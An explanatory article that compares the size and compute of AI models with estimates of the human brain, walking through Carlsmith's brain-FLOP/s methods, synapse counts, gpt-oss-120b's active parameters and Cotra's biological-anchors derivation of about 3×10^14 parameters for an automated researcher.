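# How large an AI model must be to automate scientific and engineering research, compared with the human brain

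## What is being compared: model size, the brain and research work

For most of the history of computing, the human brain was the only known system that could do scientific research, so forecasters used it to guess how large a machine would have to be to do the same. Larger AI models cost more to train and run because they need more computing power, so forecasters can use an estimate of the size needed to estimate when somebody could afford it. The best-known attempt is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It estimated that about 3×10^14 parameters would be needed, close to the number of connections between nerve cells in a brain. The retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that the report's forecast date for such AI, around the 2050s, no longer looks plausible, but that most of its disputed assumptions held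 up. A forecast date can be wrong because money or technical progress arrived faster than expected, or because the model never needed to be that large.

### How a model turns parameters into text

A language model is a neural network, which is a very long calculation containing adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random, and training gradually adjusts them over many examples until the calculation gives useful results. They then normally stay fixed while people use the model. A "large" model is one with many parameters.

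The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each new token, it runs its whole calculation once, which is called a forward pass. An embedding table turns each token in the text so far into a list of numbers, and these lists go through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, an unembedding table turns the last token's list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, usually one of the highest-scoring, and adds it to the text. The model then runs another forward pass to produce the next token, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 passes.

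Nearly all of the arithmetic consists of multiplying lists of numbers by tables of parameters. Each parameter multiplies one incoming number, and the product is added to a running total. That takes two FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic operation on real numbers as a computer stores them. A table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million parameters, so applying it takes two million FLOP. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N FLOP per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derived this count for the transformer, the design behind most language models.

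The count of 2 FLOP per parameter omits the arithmetic attention uses to compare each token with the tokens before it. This step uses no parameters but takes more arithmetic as the text grows. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because most of their texts ran to only 1,024 tokens. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from the Google DeepMind guide *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the ratio of omitted to counted arithmetic as T/(8D) for a typical design, where T is the number of tokens in view and D is the length of the list that represents each token. With D at about 8,000, the two amounts are equal at roughly 64,000 tokens. The 2 FLOP figure is therefore a good approximation for a short question. It can be far too low for an agent (a model that acts over many steps, using tools such as a code editor) with a large code base in view, unless the model's design restricts how far back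 attention reaches.

Training takes more compute per token than running the model because each forward pass is followed by a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the error. For every table multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass does two, one to find how the table's own parameters affect the error and one to carry the error signal to the previous layer. The forward pass takes two FLOP per parameter per token, so the backward pass takes four and the total is six. Training compute, the total FLOP used to set the parameters, is therefore about 6 × parameters × training tokens.

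Inference compute is the FLOP used to run the trained model, and it grows with every token the model generates. Any single use takes far less compute than training. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

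### Total and active parameters

The models discussed so far use every parameter for every token, whereas a mixture-of-experts model leaves most of them unused for any given token. Each layer has many small feed-forward parts, called "experts", instead of one big one, and only a few of them run for each token. This is now the main way production systems gain capacity without a matching rise in running costs, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026).

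OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a convenient example because it is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, so its size is known. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes 36 layers with 128 experts in each. In every layer, a small component called the router scores the experts for the current token, and the four highest-scoring experts run.

| Part of gpt-oss-120b | Total parameters (billions) | Active for one token (billions) |
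|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward experts | 114.71 | about 3.58 |
| Attention | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Embedding and unembedding tables | 1.16 | about 0.58 |
| Whole model | 116.83 | 5.13 |

The card gives the total for each part and both figures for the whole model. The rest of the last column is calculated from these. Four of the 128 experts are active, so their active share is one thirty-second of 114.71 billion. Of the two tables, only the unembedding counts as active, because the embedding is a lookup and involves no multiplication.

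One forward pass of gpt-oss-120b therefore takes about 10 billion FLOP, two for each active parameter. A dense model of the same total size, which uses all its parameters for every token, would need about 234 billion, or 23 times as much. All the experts in gpt-oss-120b still have to be kept in memory, because the next token may use any of them. *Tying the Loop* (2026) tries to reduce this memory use by letting layers share experts. OpenAI stored the experts' parameters at 4.25 bits each, which reduces the whole file to 60.8 GiB and lets the model run on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor.

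### Why forecasters ask about research

Forecasters ask how large a model must be to do research, rather than to drive a lorry or run a shop, because automated research can speed up further research. Human researchers are scarce and take decades to raise and educate, while a trained model can run in as many copies as the available computers can hold. If those copies can do research, some can work on better AI and cheaper chips, which allows more and better copies to do more research.

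Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, defined this target in *Forecasting transformative AI* as AI that can automate essentially "all of the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement". Karnofsky called it PASTA, a process for automating scientific and technological advancement, and many later discussions use this definition. Examples of these activities include learning science from textbooks as well as a person can, and pushing a field forward by asking questions, running analyses and writing papers. The definition sets no figure for the speed-up, so a system that made science a tenth faster and one that made it a hundred times faster could both qualify.

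Automating research also does not require one giant model. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, expects AI systems to take on increasingly broad parts of the work until some combination of them covers enough of it. If he is right, the required model size is set by the system doing the most demanding work, and the others can be smaller.

Language models can take over research labour, meaning the thinking, coding, experiment design, analysis and judgement of researchers and engineers. Physical work is harder to hand over, and some steps, such as growing a cell culture, don't go faster with a larger model.

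Even when it refers only to research labour, "automating research" can mean very different things. At the lowest threshold, a model helps researchers, who run every project and give the model tasks such as finding papers, writing a script or checking a calculation.

A higher threshold is doing a large share of researchers' tasks. The model would take over the work that once filled most of their hours, while people set directions, check results and do what the model can't. Some of the tasks Carlsmith uses to illustrate what a brain can do would belong at this level. One is to read a description of a complex software problem and write working code for it within an hour. Another is to review a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* as well as an average peer reviewer would, given a week.

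At the highest threshold, AI replaces human researchers and engineers entirely, and projects start, proceed and finish at least as well as before. Taken literally, the term PASTA refers to this threshold.

Automating all of a researcher's work would speed up research far more than automating most of it. If AI instantly did the tasks that fill 90% of a researcher's hours, the researcher could finish at most ten times as many projects, because the remaining tenth would still take human time. At 99%, the limit would be a hundred times as many. Only automating every task removes the limit, and the last tasks may well be the ones that need the most capable model. A model large enough to help with coding could therefore be far too small to replace researchers. The lower thresholds still matter for full automation because, as Karnofsky notes, AI that falls short of PASTA may help researchers make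 computing cheaper, and so make larger models affordable.

### Three comparisons with the brain

"As big as a human brain" can refer to three different quantities:

- Parameters against synapses. Does a model need as many parameters as a brain has synapses, the connections between nerve cells?
- FLOP/s against the brain's FLOP/s. Does a running model need to do as many operations per second as it would take to match what a brain does?
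- Training compute against a lifetime of learning. Does training a model take as many operations in total as a brain gets through while a child grows into a capable adult?

A parameter in a neural network does a similar job to a synapse in the brain. When a signal crosses a synapse, it makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire, and neuroscientists often summarize the strength of that effect as one number, the synaptic weight. But synaptic weights keep changing as a person learns, whereas a model's parameters usually stay fixed once training ends. The comparison also depends on which parameters are counted. Karnofsky's summary of Cotra's method essentially equates synapses with parameters, and it excludes mixture-of-experts models when it names the largest models of the time. Excluding them was workable in 2021, but for gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model, the choice between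 total and active parameters changes the count by a factor of 23.

Operations per second are also an awkward measure because a model's speed depends on how it is run. With the same parameters and the same output, gpt-oss-120b uses about 10^11 FLOP/s at ten tokens a second and about 10^13 at a thousand. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, Cotra addressed this by measuring FLOP per "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a model that used a thousand times the brain's FLOP/s but read 3,000 to 4,000 words a second would match the brain on this measure.

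The comparison with a lifetime of learning uses a total, which Epoch AI describes as the brain's operations added up from birth to age 32, or about a billion seconds. If the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s is ten times too high, the lifetime total is also ten times too high. The comparison also assumes that a brain's training begins at birth, although evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain. Cotra made a separate, vastly larger estimate that counts the activity of nervous systems since the first neurons.

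The same model can be far below the brain on one measure and above it on another, because a developer can change one quantity with little effect on the others. Adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model raises its total parameter count but barely changes the arithmetic per token. Faster hardware raises FLOP/s without changing the parameter count. Training on twice as much text doubles the training compute but doesn't make the finished model larger or slower.

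### Enough or necessary

People also tend to confuse two claims about brain scale. One is that it is sufficient, so a model with the brain's resources could do research. The other is that it is necessary, so no smaller model could.

Carlsmith uses a bridge to explain the difference between an amount that is enough and one that is required. Someone wants to build a brick bridge over a river, and the only bridge they know of there is made of steel. By working out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel, the builder might conclude that 100,000 bricks are enough. The builder still wouldn't know whether 20,000 would also do, because studying one bridge does not show how efficient a bridge can be. Most estimates based on the brain likewise give an amount that would be enough, which Carlsmith observes is generally easier to show than that an amount is required.

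When Carlsmith says "enough", he assumes ample memory, fast movement of data within the machine, and the right software, which may be very hard to create. So a brain-sized model that was poor at research would not necessarily disprove the claim that this size is enough, since the fault might lie in its training. The claim that a model must be this large is much easier to disprove, because a single smaller model that does the work would refute it.

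There is still some reason to think that automating research requires a model comparable to the brain. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, told Carlsmith to expect that at least some tasks use most of the brain's resources and that the brain does them about as efficiently as possible. Carlsmith did not investigate the idea. If research includes such a task, a much smaller model might do most of a researcher's work but never replace the researcher. However, the brain also spends resources on balance, vision and much else that a research model can do without, so a smaller model might be enough. Carlsmith's estimates are also for one ordinary brain, not a "superbrain" that matches the best human at everything. Research as a whole draws on many people with different training, so a single model meant to replace a whole research institute might need to be larger than a comparison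 with one scientist's brain suggests.

The answer also depends on whether "necessary" means necessary in principle or necessary with the methods developers have. A small network that could do research might be mathematically possible even if no known training procedure can produce it. Cotra roughly allows for this by assuming a model about ten times the size of a brain, in case artificial networks are less efficient than biological ones. Karnofsky accepts that the true requirement could be above or below that figure. The size needed in practice depends on training methods as well as on the task, so it can fall from one year to the next even if nobody learns anything new about the brain.

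## How large the human brain is when measured as a computer

### Neurons and synapses

Comparing a model's parameters with the human brain's synapses requires a synapse count. Nobody has counted them all, so researchers estimate the total, usually by multiplying the number of neurons (nerve cells) by the average number of synapses on each.

The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. This figure comes from a 2009 study by Azevedo and colleagues, who broke down the brains of four men aged 50 to 71 into a liquid full of loose cell nuclei, stained the nuclei from neurons and counted them in small samples. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that with so few brains the 95% confidence interval for the average is 73 to 99 billion. A later study used the same technique on the brains of five women aged 71 to 84 and found an average of only 67 billion,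 with an interval of about 61 to 73 billion. Goriely finds that differences in age, sex and brain weight don't clearly explain the gap. The later study came from Roberto Lent's group, but Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, still defends the higher figure. The dispute hardly affects comparisons with AI, because 67 billion is only about a fifth below 86 billion, while estimates of the number of synapses differ by a factor of ten.

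Most neurons are in the cerebellum, which is at the back of the brain and helps to coordinate movement. It has about 69 billion, or 80%, according to the studies Carlsmith cites. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer used for language and reasoning, has only about 16 billion, or 19%, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. That review also lists three counts of cortical neurons with averages of 10, 16.5 and 21 billion, and *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives a range of 12 to 16 billion.

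Most of the brain's synapses are in the cortex. The cerebellum has four-fifths of the neurons but probably only a few per cent of the synapses, because most of its neurons are tiny granule cells that receive only four or five connections each. Its 50 billion granule cells account for about 2×10^11 synapses, and its 15 million or so Purkinje cells, with very roughly 100,000 synapses each, add another 1.5×10^12. An average cortical neuron has about 7,000 synapses, and *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases* puts the cortical total at 1.5×10^14. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* gives a similar figure of about 10^14 for cortical spines, the small bumps on a neuron where most excitatory synapses sit.

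Carlsmith uses a wider range of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, which corresponds to about 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. The top of that range looks too high. If nearly all synapses are in the cortex, 10^15 synapses would require an average of about 60,000 per cortical neuron, twice the roughly 30,000 that a large cortical neuron can form.

The way synapses are counted can also change the total by a factor of two. *On human nanoscale synaptome* multiplies the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron, then halves the result because each synapse joins two cells and would otherwise be counted twice. Halving is correct if the average includes both the connections a neuron sends and those it receives, but it makes the total too low if the average includes only one kind.

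### Counting the signals

How much a brain computes depends on how often its synapses carry signals and how many arithmetic operations each signal counts as. Carlsmith's 2020 report estimates the brain's FLOP/s in four ways. He gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the arithmetic needed to model the signals between cells in enough detail to reproduce what a brain can do.

When a neuron fires, a brief electrical pulse known as a spike runs along its output fibre to its synapses. At each synapse, the spike can raise or lower the voltage of the receiving cell, which fires in turn if its voltage passes a threshold. The basic calculation is therefore:

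FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but spikes use so much energy that the average rate is much lower. In a 2003 study of the cortex's energy use, Lennie calculated an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, and found that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1. Several older estimates assumed an average of about 100.

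In the simplest model, processing a spike at a synapse takes one FLOP, which adds the synapse's weight to the receiving cell's voltage. Carlsmith's high figure of 100 FLOP leaves room for details this model omits. For example, the effect of a real spike builds up and fades over several milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP to model this.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
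| Synapses | 10^14 | 3×10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| FLOP/s for the whole brain | 10^13 | about 10^15 | 10^17 |

The low and high columns are Carlsmith's, and the middle column is the midpoint of each range in orders of magnitude. The middle estimate and Carlsmith's own best guess for a brain model of this kind are both around 10^15 FLOP/s.

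A model of the brain must also compute when each neuron fires. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but a simulation may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second or more, so neurons and synapses need similar amounts of computation. A simple model by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. The more detailed Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the flow of charged particles through the cell's membrane, would take about 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks they include more detail than a simulation needs to reproduce the brain's abilities.

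Learning changes the strength of synapses, and Carlsmith allows up to another 100 FLOP per spike for it, though most of the learning rules he considered would need far less. He expects the brain's other signals, such as hormones and the activity of non-neuronal cells, to add little because they are mostly slower, rarer or less precisely targeted. Since all these figures are so rough, he keeps the overall range at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

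The method could underestimate the brain's computation because it counts arithmetic at a synapse only when a spike arrives. If a faithful model had to update every synapse each millisecond, even one FLOP per update would require 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s.

The method could also give far too high a figure, as Carlsmith shows by applying it to a computer chip. The V100, a graphics processor, has about 2×10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and get 2×10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, 200,000 times fewer, because each FLOP takes many transistors. A useful operation in the brain might likewise take many synapses.

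### Scaling up from the eye

The functional method takes the FLOP/s of a machine that can already do the job of one part of the brain, and scales that figure up to the whole brain. This avoids the question of which biological details matter.

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye that processes images. About a million nerve fibres carry the retina's output. Moravec assumed that each fibre signals edges or motion in one small patch of the scene ten times a second. Based on his work on robot vision, he estimated that each signal takes 100 calculations to produce. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10^9 calculations per second for the retina. The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy, which Moravec rounded to 100,000, so his estimate for the whole brain is 10^14 calculations per second.

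Carlsmith gets 10^12 to 10^13 if he scales Moravec's figure by the number of neurons instead of by weight, and 10^14 to 10^15 if he scales it by the number of synapses. The retina also does more than Moravec allowed for, such as adapting to changes in brightness and anticipating where a moving object will be.

More recent neural networks that predict the spikes of individual retinal cells need far more arithmetic, roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives an estimate of 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence for a higher figure, because researchers had not established how small such networks could be, and predicting every spike may take more arithmetic than performing the retina's function.

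Carlsmith also applied the method to the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, labels photographs about as accurately as a person and uses 10^9 FLOP for each. People recognize about ten images a second, so the network would need 10^10 FLOP/s to match their speed. Carlsmith's middle case assumes that this kind of recognition uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, and that a network that fully matched human vision would need 100 times as much computation. Scaled up to the whole brain, this gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. With his other assumptions, the estimates range from 10^13 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

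Carlsmith calls the inputs "very made-up" and questions the calculation itself, which he compares to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The visual cortex also handles movement, position and prediction, so there may be no definite share of it that does what an image classifier does.

### Energy and communication

The limit method gives only an upper bound. According to Landauer's principle, proposed in 1961, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature, that is 3×10^-21 joules. The brain uses at most about 20 joules a second, so it can erase no more than about 7×10^21 bits a second.

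To turn this into FLOP/s, Carlsmith estimates how many bits an ordinary FLOP erases. A FLOP takes in two numbers and produces one, so it erases at least one number's worth of bits. With 8-bit numbers, a computer using as much power as the brain could do at most about 10^21 FLOP/s. Today's digital multipliers erase many more bits at intermediate steps, which would lower the maximum to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

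The argument is not conclusive, because the brain doesn't necessarily perform anything like a FLOP. In principle, a machine can do long computations while erasing very little, if it keeps enough information to reverse each step. If the brain worked that way, its energy use would put no useful limit on its computing. Carlsmith still thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed the ceiling, partly because the brain shows no sign of using energy so efficiently. A single spike in the cortex releases at least ten billion times kT, and it does little more than signal to other cells that the neuron has fired.

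The communication method estimates the brain's computing power from the rate at which signals pass between its cells. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimated this rate. It also looked at a few existing computers, which could do nearly 600 FLOP for each signal they passed between points in a network. If the brain has the same ratio, it performs about 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s. But the ratio reflects how engineers chose to build those machines, and the brain might do much more or much less computing per signal. Carlsmith did not check the estimate, and he included the method mainly to encourage further work.

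### The overall estimate and a lifetime of computing

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match what the brain does, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. These are his personal judgements. He trained in philosophy and consulted more than 30 experts, and he warns that those who agreed to talk may lean towards lower figures.

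Nobody has been able to test such estimates by building a working model of even a simple nervous system. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, no simulation of the worm behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. This failure shows how little anyone knows about which details matter, but not that neurons need more FLOP/s than he allows, because lack of computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle.

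At the central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, a human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first 32 years, which is about a billion seconds. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with a capacity of about 4×10^17 FLOP/s, could do that much arithmetic in 29 days.

Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s implies 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP over a lifetime. The choice of age matters much less, since counting only the first 20 years would reduce the total by only about a third. Training a neural network takes three times as much arithmetic per token as running it, but the lifetime figure doesn't need to be tripled because Carlsmith's FLOP/s already include an allowance for learning. The figure also includes everything else a brain does in those years, such as processing the day's events during sleep and keeping the body upright.

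### What one synapse is worth

Treating one synapse as one parameter is a convenient assumption, and there is evidence that it is wrong in both directions.

A parameter's capacity is easy to state because the developer chooses how many bits to store it in. The best-known measurement for synapses comes from Bartol and colleagues (2015), who searched a small piece of rat brain for places where one neuron's output fibre made two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Such pairs have received the same signals, so any difference in their size shows how imprecisely the brain sets it. The pairs matched so closely that about 26 sizes could be told apart across the full range. Specifying one of 26 sizes takes 4.7 bits, which Bartol and colleagues treat as a minimum.

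By that measure, a synapse holds about as much information as one of the expert parameters in gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI stores at 4.25 bits each. Other estimates Carlsmith cites range from a quarter of a bit to 5 bits, and some synapses may have only two distinguishable strengths. But a synapse may store more than its current strength. Benna and Fusi (2016) model it as several linked quantities that change at different speeds, which helps a network learn new things without overwriting old ones. Such a synapse would correspond to several parameters.

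The strongest evidence for a much higher value comes from attempts to imitate a whole neuron. Signals travel from the synapses to the cell body along branching fibres called dendrites, and can strengthen or weaken one another on the way. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a very detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. They needed a network with seven layers, but a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough when they removed the effect of one type of receptor from the neuron model.

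Carlsmith's breakdown of the seven-layer network implies that it has about 9 million parameters, or roughly 7,000 for each of the neuron's 1,278 inputs. Running the network takes about 2×10^10 FLOP/s. At that rate per neuron, a brain with 100 billion neurons would need 2×10^21 FLOP/s, two million times Carlsmith's central estimate.

There are good reasons to doubt that total. Beniaguev and colleagues expect that a smaller network could also predict a neuron's output. Their network also reproduces the precise timing of spikes, which the brain may not always depend on. And a system can be hard to predict without being good at computing. Forecasting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, for example, but a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test, teaching a single living neuron to recognize handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence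 that simple models greatly underestimate the computing power of neurons. Paul Christiano, one of Carlsmith's advisers, was very sceptical that it would work.

A synapse would be worth less than a parameter if the brain needs many synapses to do one parameter's job. Synapses are unreliable, and at some of them fewer than one spike in ten releases any of the chemical that carries the signal across. The brain can make up for this by using many cells to represent the same thing, which a digital computer doesn't need to do. Recordings are consistent with a lot of duplication, since about ten variables can largely describe the activity in local networks of thousands of neurons.

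Many synapses may also never receive much training. The human genome holds at most about a gigabyte, far too little to specify the strength of each of the brain's 10^14 synapses. Experience would have to set the rest, at a rate of 100,000 synapses per second over a billion seconds of life. Perhaps most of them keep the rough strength they had when they formed. This argument is suggestive at best, because one experience can adjust many synapses at once, just as one training step adjusts all the parameters of a dense model.

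Estimates of how much people remember are far below the brain's apparent storage capacity. At 4.7 bits each, 10^14 synapses could hold 4.7×10^14 bits, or about 59 terabytes. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much an adult retains from experience, based partly on how fast people take in and lose information. His estimates were around 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes, which is about one bit for every 100,000 synapses.

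Landauer suspected that the spare capacity lets people retrieve facts so flexibly and creatively. If so, a system that stored the same facts in less space might remember as much as a person but use it less well. His figure also largely leaves out skills such as recognizing a face in poor light or following an argument, which may take up far more of the brain than the facts a person can recall.

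## The argument from brain size to a required model size

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) converts an estimate of the brain's computation into an estimate of how many parameters a model needs. She starts from Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s and, in a few steps, arrives at about 3×10^14 parameters.

Cotra defines transformative AI (TAI) as AI that would make the economy grow ten times as fast, so that output doubled about every two and a half years instead of every 25. A model could do this by speeding up research, and for that case she pictures an "automated scientist/engineer" that can do the hardest parts of the work and absorb new ideas quickly. The 3×10^14 figure is therefore an estimate for a model that could replace researchers. She thought the training methods of 2020 would probably be enough for simpler jobs, such as finding citations, summarizing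 papers and writing routine code. She judged the code-completion tools of the time to be slightly useful already, and two of them ran on models with only 0.37 and 1.5 billion parameters.

### From FLOP/s to parameters

The first step multiplies the brain's FLOP/s by ten. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Cotra explained this as the net effect of two adjustments. A transformative model might need only a tenth of the brain's computing power, because it doesn't have to do everything a person can. But human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones, by a couple of orders of magnitude in her estimate. The net tenfold increase gives 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, or 10^16 FLOP/s for a model working at human speed.

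The next quantity is the number of FLOP per parameter in each forward pass. Within one type of network, this ratio stays roughly constant as the network grows, because doubling the FLOP per pass usually means doubling the parameters. Cotra put the ratio at 1 to 100 for typical designs. The networks with higher ratios mostly process images, and she thought them a poor guide to a transformative model.

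The number of forward passes per second is harder to settle, because developers can run a model as fast as their hardware allows. Cotra asks how many passes a model would need to keep up with a person, and answers 0.1 to 10, based on three comparisons:

- A synapse in the brain carries a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second, and a parameter might work at the same rate.
- People speak about 2.5 words a second, read about four and type little more than one, so a language model that handles one token per pass would need a few passes a second.
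- People take about 250 milliseconds to react to something, and fighter pilots and top video-game players take closer to 100. A model that chose one action per pass would need four to ten passes a second to match them.

Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. A model running at 10^16 FLOP/s would then have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters.

The midpoint of that range on a log scale is 10^15 parameters. Cotra chose a lower figure because a model with fewer parameters needs less training data, which gives researchers a reason to get more arithmetic out of each parameter. She used a ratio of about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, and dividing 10^16 FLOP/s by 30 gives about 3×10^14 parameters. She applied the ratio by shifting her whole probability distribution for FLOP/s down by 1.5 orders of magnitude.

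That shortcut understates the uncertainty in the parameter count. It shifts the distribution without widening it, so it leaves out the uncertainty about the ratio, which could be 100 times higher or lower than the middle of its range. Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's FLOP/s could also be off by a factor of 100 in either direction. If the two errors are independent, they combine to nearly three orders of magnitude each way, so the plausible range runs from under 10^12 parameters to over 10^17.

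The final figure is close to the number of synapses in a brain, but this is not independent evidence that a parameter is equivalent to a synapse, because the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s was based on a synapse count. It multiplied 3×10^14 synapses by about three FLOP a second each to get 10^15 FLOP/s. Multiplying by 10 and dividing by 30 cancels the factor of three and leaves the number of synapses.

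Language models give a rough check on the ratio. A dense model does 2 FLOP per parameter per forward pass, near the bottom of Cotra's range. At a human reading speed of about five tokens a second, it does 10 FLOP per parameter per second, so one running at 10^16 FLOP/s would have 10^15 parameters, three times her figure.

Mixture-of-experts models fall outside the range. For example, gpt-oss-120b does about 10 billion FLOP per pass and has 117 billion parameters, or less than 0.1 FLOP per parameter. A model with the same proportions, running at 10^16 FLOP/s and processing five tokens a second, would have 10^15 active parameters and about 2×10^16 in total. Cotra mentions an early mixture-of-experts model, GShard, as an exception to her rule. The 3×10^14 figure makes most sense as a count of active parameters, since only those are used in the arithmetic for each pass.

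### From parameters to training compute

Cotra needed a parameter count mainly to work out how much training the model would take. Her formula is:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's FLOP per subjective second and P is its number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of training samples the model needs, where K and α are constants fitted to existing results. H, the effective horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds each sample lasts. This is how much experience it takes during training to determine whether a small change has made the model better or worse, which is one token for predicting the next word but might be years for choosing a research project.

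In a worked example, Cotra uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, so a model ten times as large needs about six times as many lessons. For a model with 3×10^14 parameters, the formula gives 6.5×10^14 lessons. Training takes about 6.5×10^30 FLOP if each lesson lasts one second and 2×10^38 FLOP if each lasts a year. These results agree with her reported medians, which run from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP depending on the horizon.

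The model is the same size at both ends of that range. All seven orders of magnitude come from the horizon length, which Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty. A longer horizon increases the compute needed to train a model of that size.

Her argument for long horizons starts from how slowly neural networks learn. OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 3,000 years to read, yet it was much less useful than a person in almost any job that depends on language. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, needed the equivalent of 400,000 years of practice, while human professionals take a few years. A model doing original research couldn't learn a brand-new field this way, because thousands of years' worth of examples wouldn't exist.

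Cotra therefore expected that developers would have to train a model to be good at learning, which researchers call meta-learning. Evolution seems to have made animals good at learning through selection over whole generations, which lasted months or years. She took a horizon of that length as a natural starting point.

She also gives reasons to expect shorter horizons. People can reward a step that they know will pay off later, as adults do when they praise a child for doing homework. A model can also learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. And some long problems consist mostly of short ones. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota trained with a horizon of two minutes but beat human players in games of about 20 minutes, because its excellent tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

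### The genome anchor

The estimate of 3×10^14 parameters depends on the assumption that a future model will do about as much arithmetic per parameter as today's networks. Cotra drops this assumption in another of her biological anchors, the genome anchor. There she keeps the 10^16 FLOP per subjective second but gives the model only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, at most about 10^9.

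The reasoning is that evolution shaped the brain by adjusting the genome, much as training shapes a model by adjusting its parameters. The genome contains instructions for building a brain that can learn physics and English, but not the knowledge itself.

A model with fewer parameters needs fewer training examples, so training takes much less compute. With a one-year horizon, the formula gives about 10^34 FLOP, less than one ten-thousandth of the figure for the larger model.

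But the model would have to do about ten million FLOP per parameter per subjective second, some 300,000 times Cotra's usual ratio. Cotra notes that such a design is possible in principle. Her closest example is the chess computer Deep Blue, which scored positions with a modest set of learned numbers and relied on hand-written software for the rest. None of the large neural networks of 2020 came close to such a high ratio, and she gave the genome anchor less weight than the brain-sized estimates.

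Even if the anchor were right, it wouldn't follow that a one-gigabyte file could do research, because scientists learn their subject after birth. A model built on this plan would have few parameters at the end of training, but it would need a large memory to store what it learned afterwards.

### Enough, or needed?

The human brain shows that some system with the brain's resources can do research. Cotra's argument for treating a similar amount as a requirement rests on how capable an AI must be to transform the economy. She told Filan that a "virtual human", able to do any job a person can do remotely at about the same cost and speed, would be enough, but she thought something far less capable would not be.

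A much less capable model may be inadequate, but concluding that a much smaller one would be too requires assuming that a small model can't be as capable as a brain. Cotra allows for the opposite possibility, that human designs are inefficient and even a brain-sized model would fall short. Her derivation has no step to account for the possibility that some other design could do the same work with a hundredth of the parameters.

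The estimate also assumes that one model does everything. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's earlier review of Cotra's report, *Biological Anchors*, she thought it more likely that many interacting systems would transform the economy together, as many inventions did in the Industrial Revolution. Each of those systems could have fewer than 3×10^14 parameters. Cotra saw a single training run as a useful upper bound but found other reasons to see it as a lower bound, so she compromised by using it as her central estimate.

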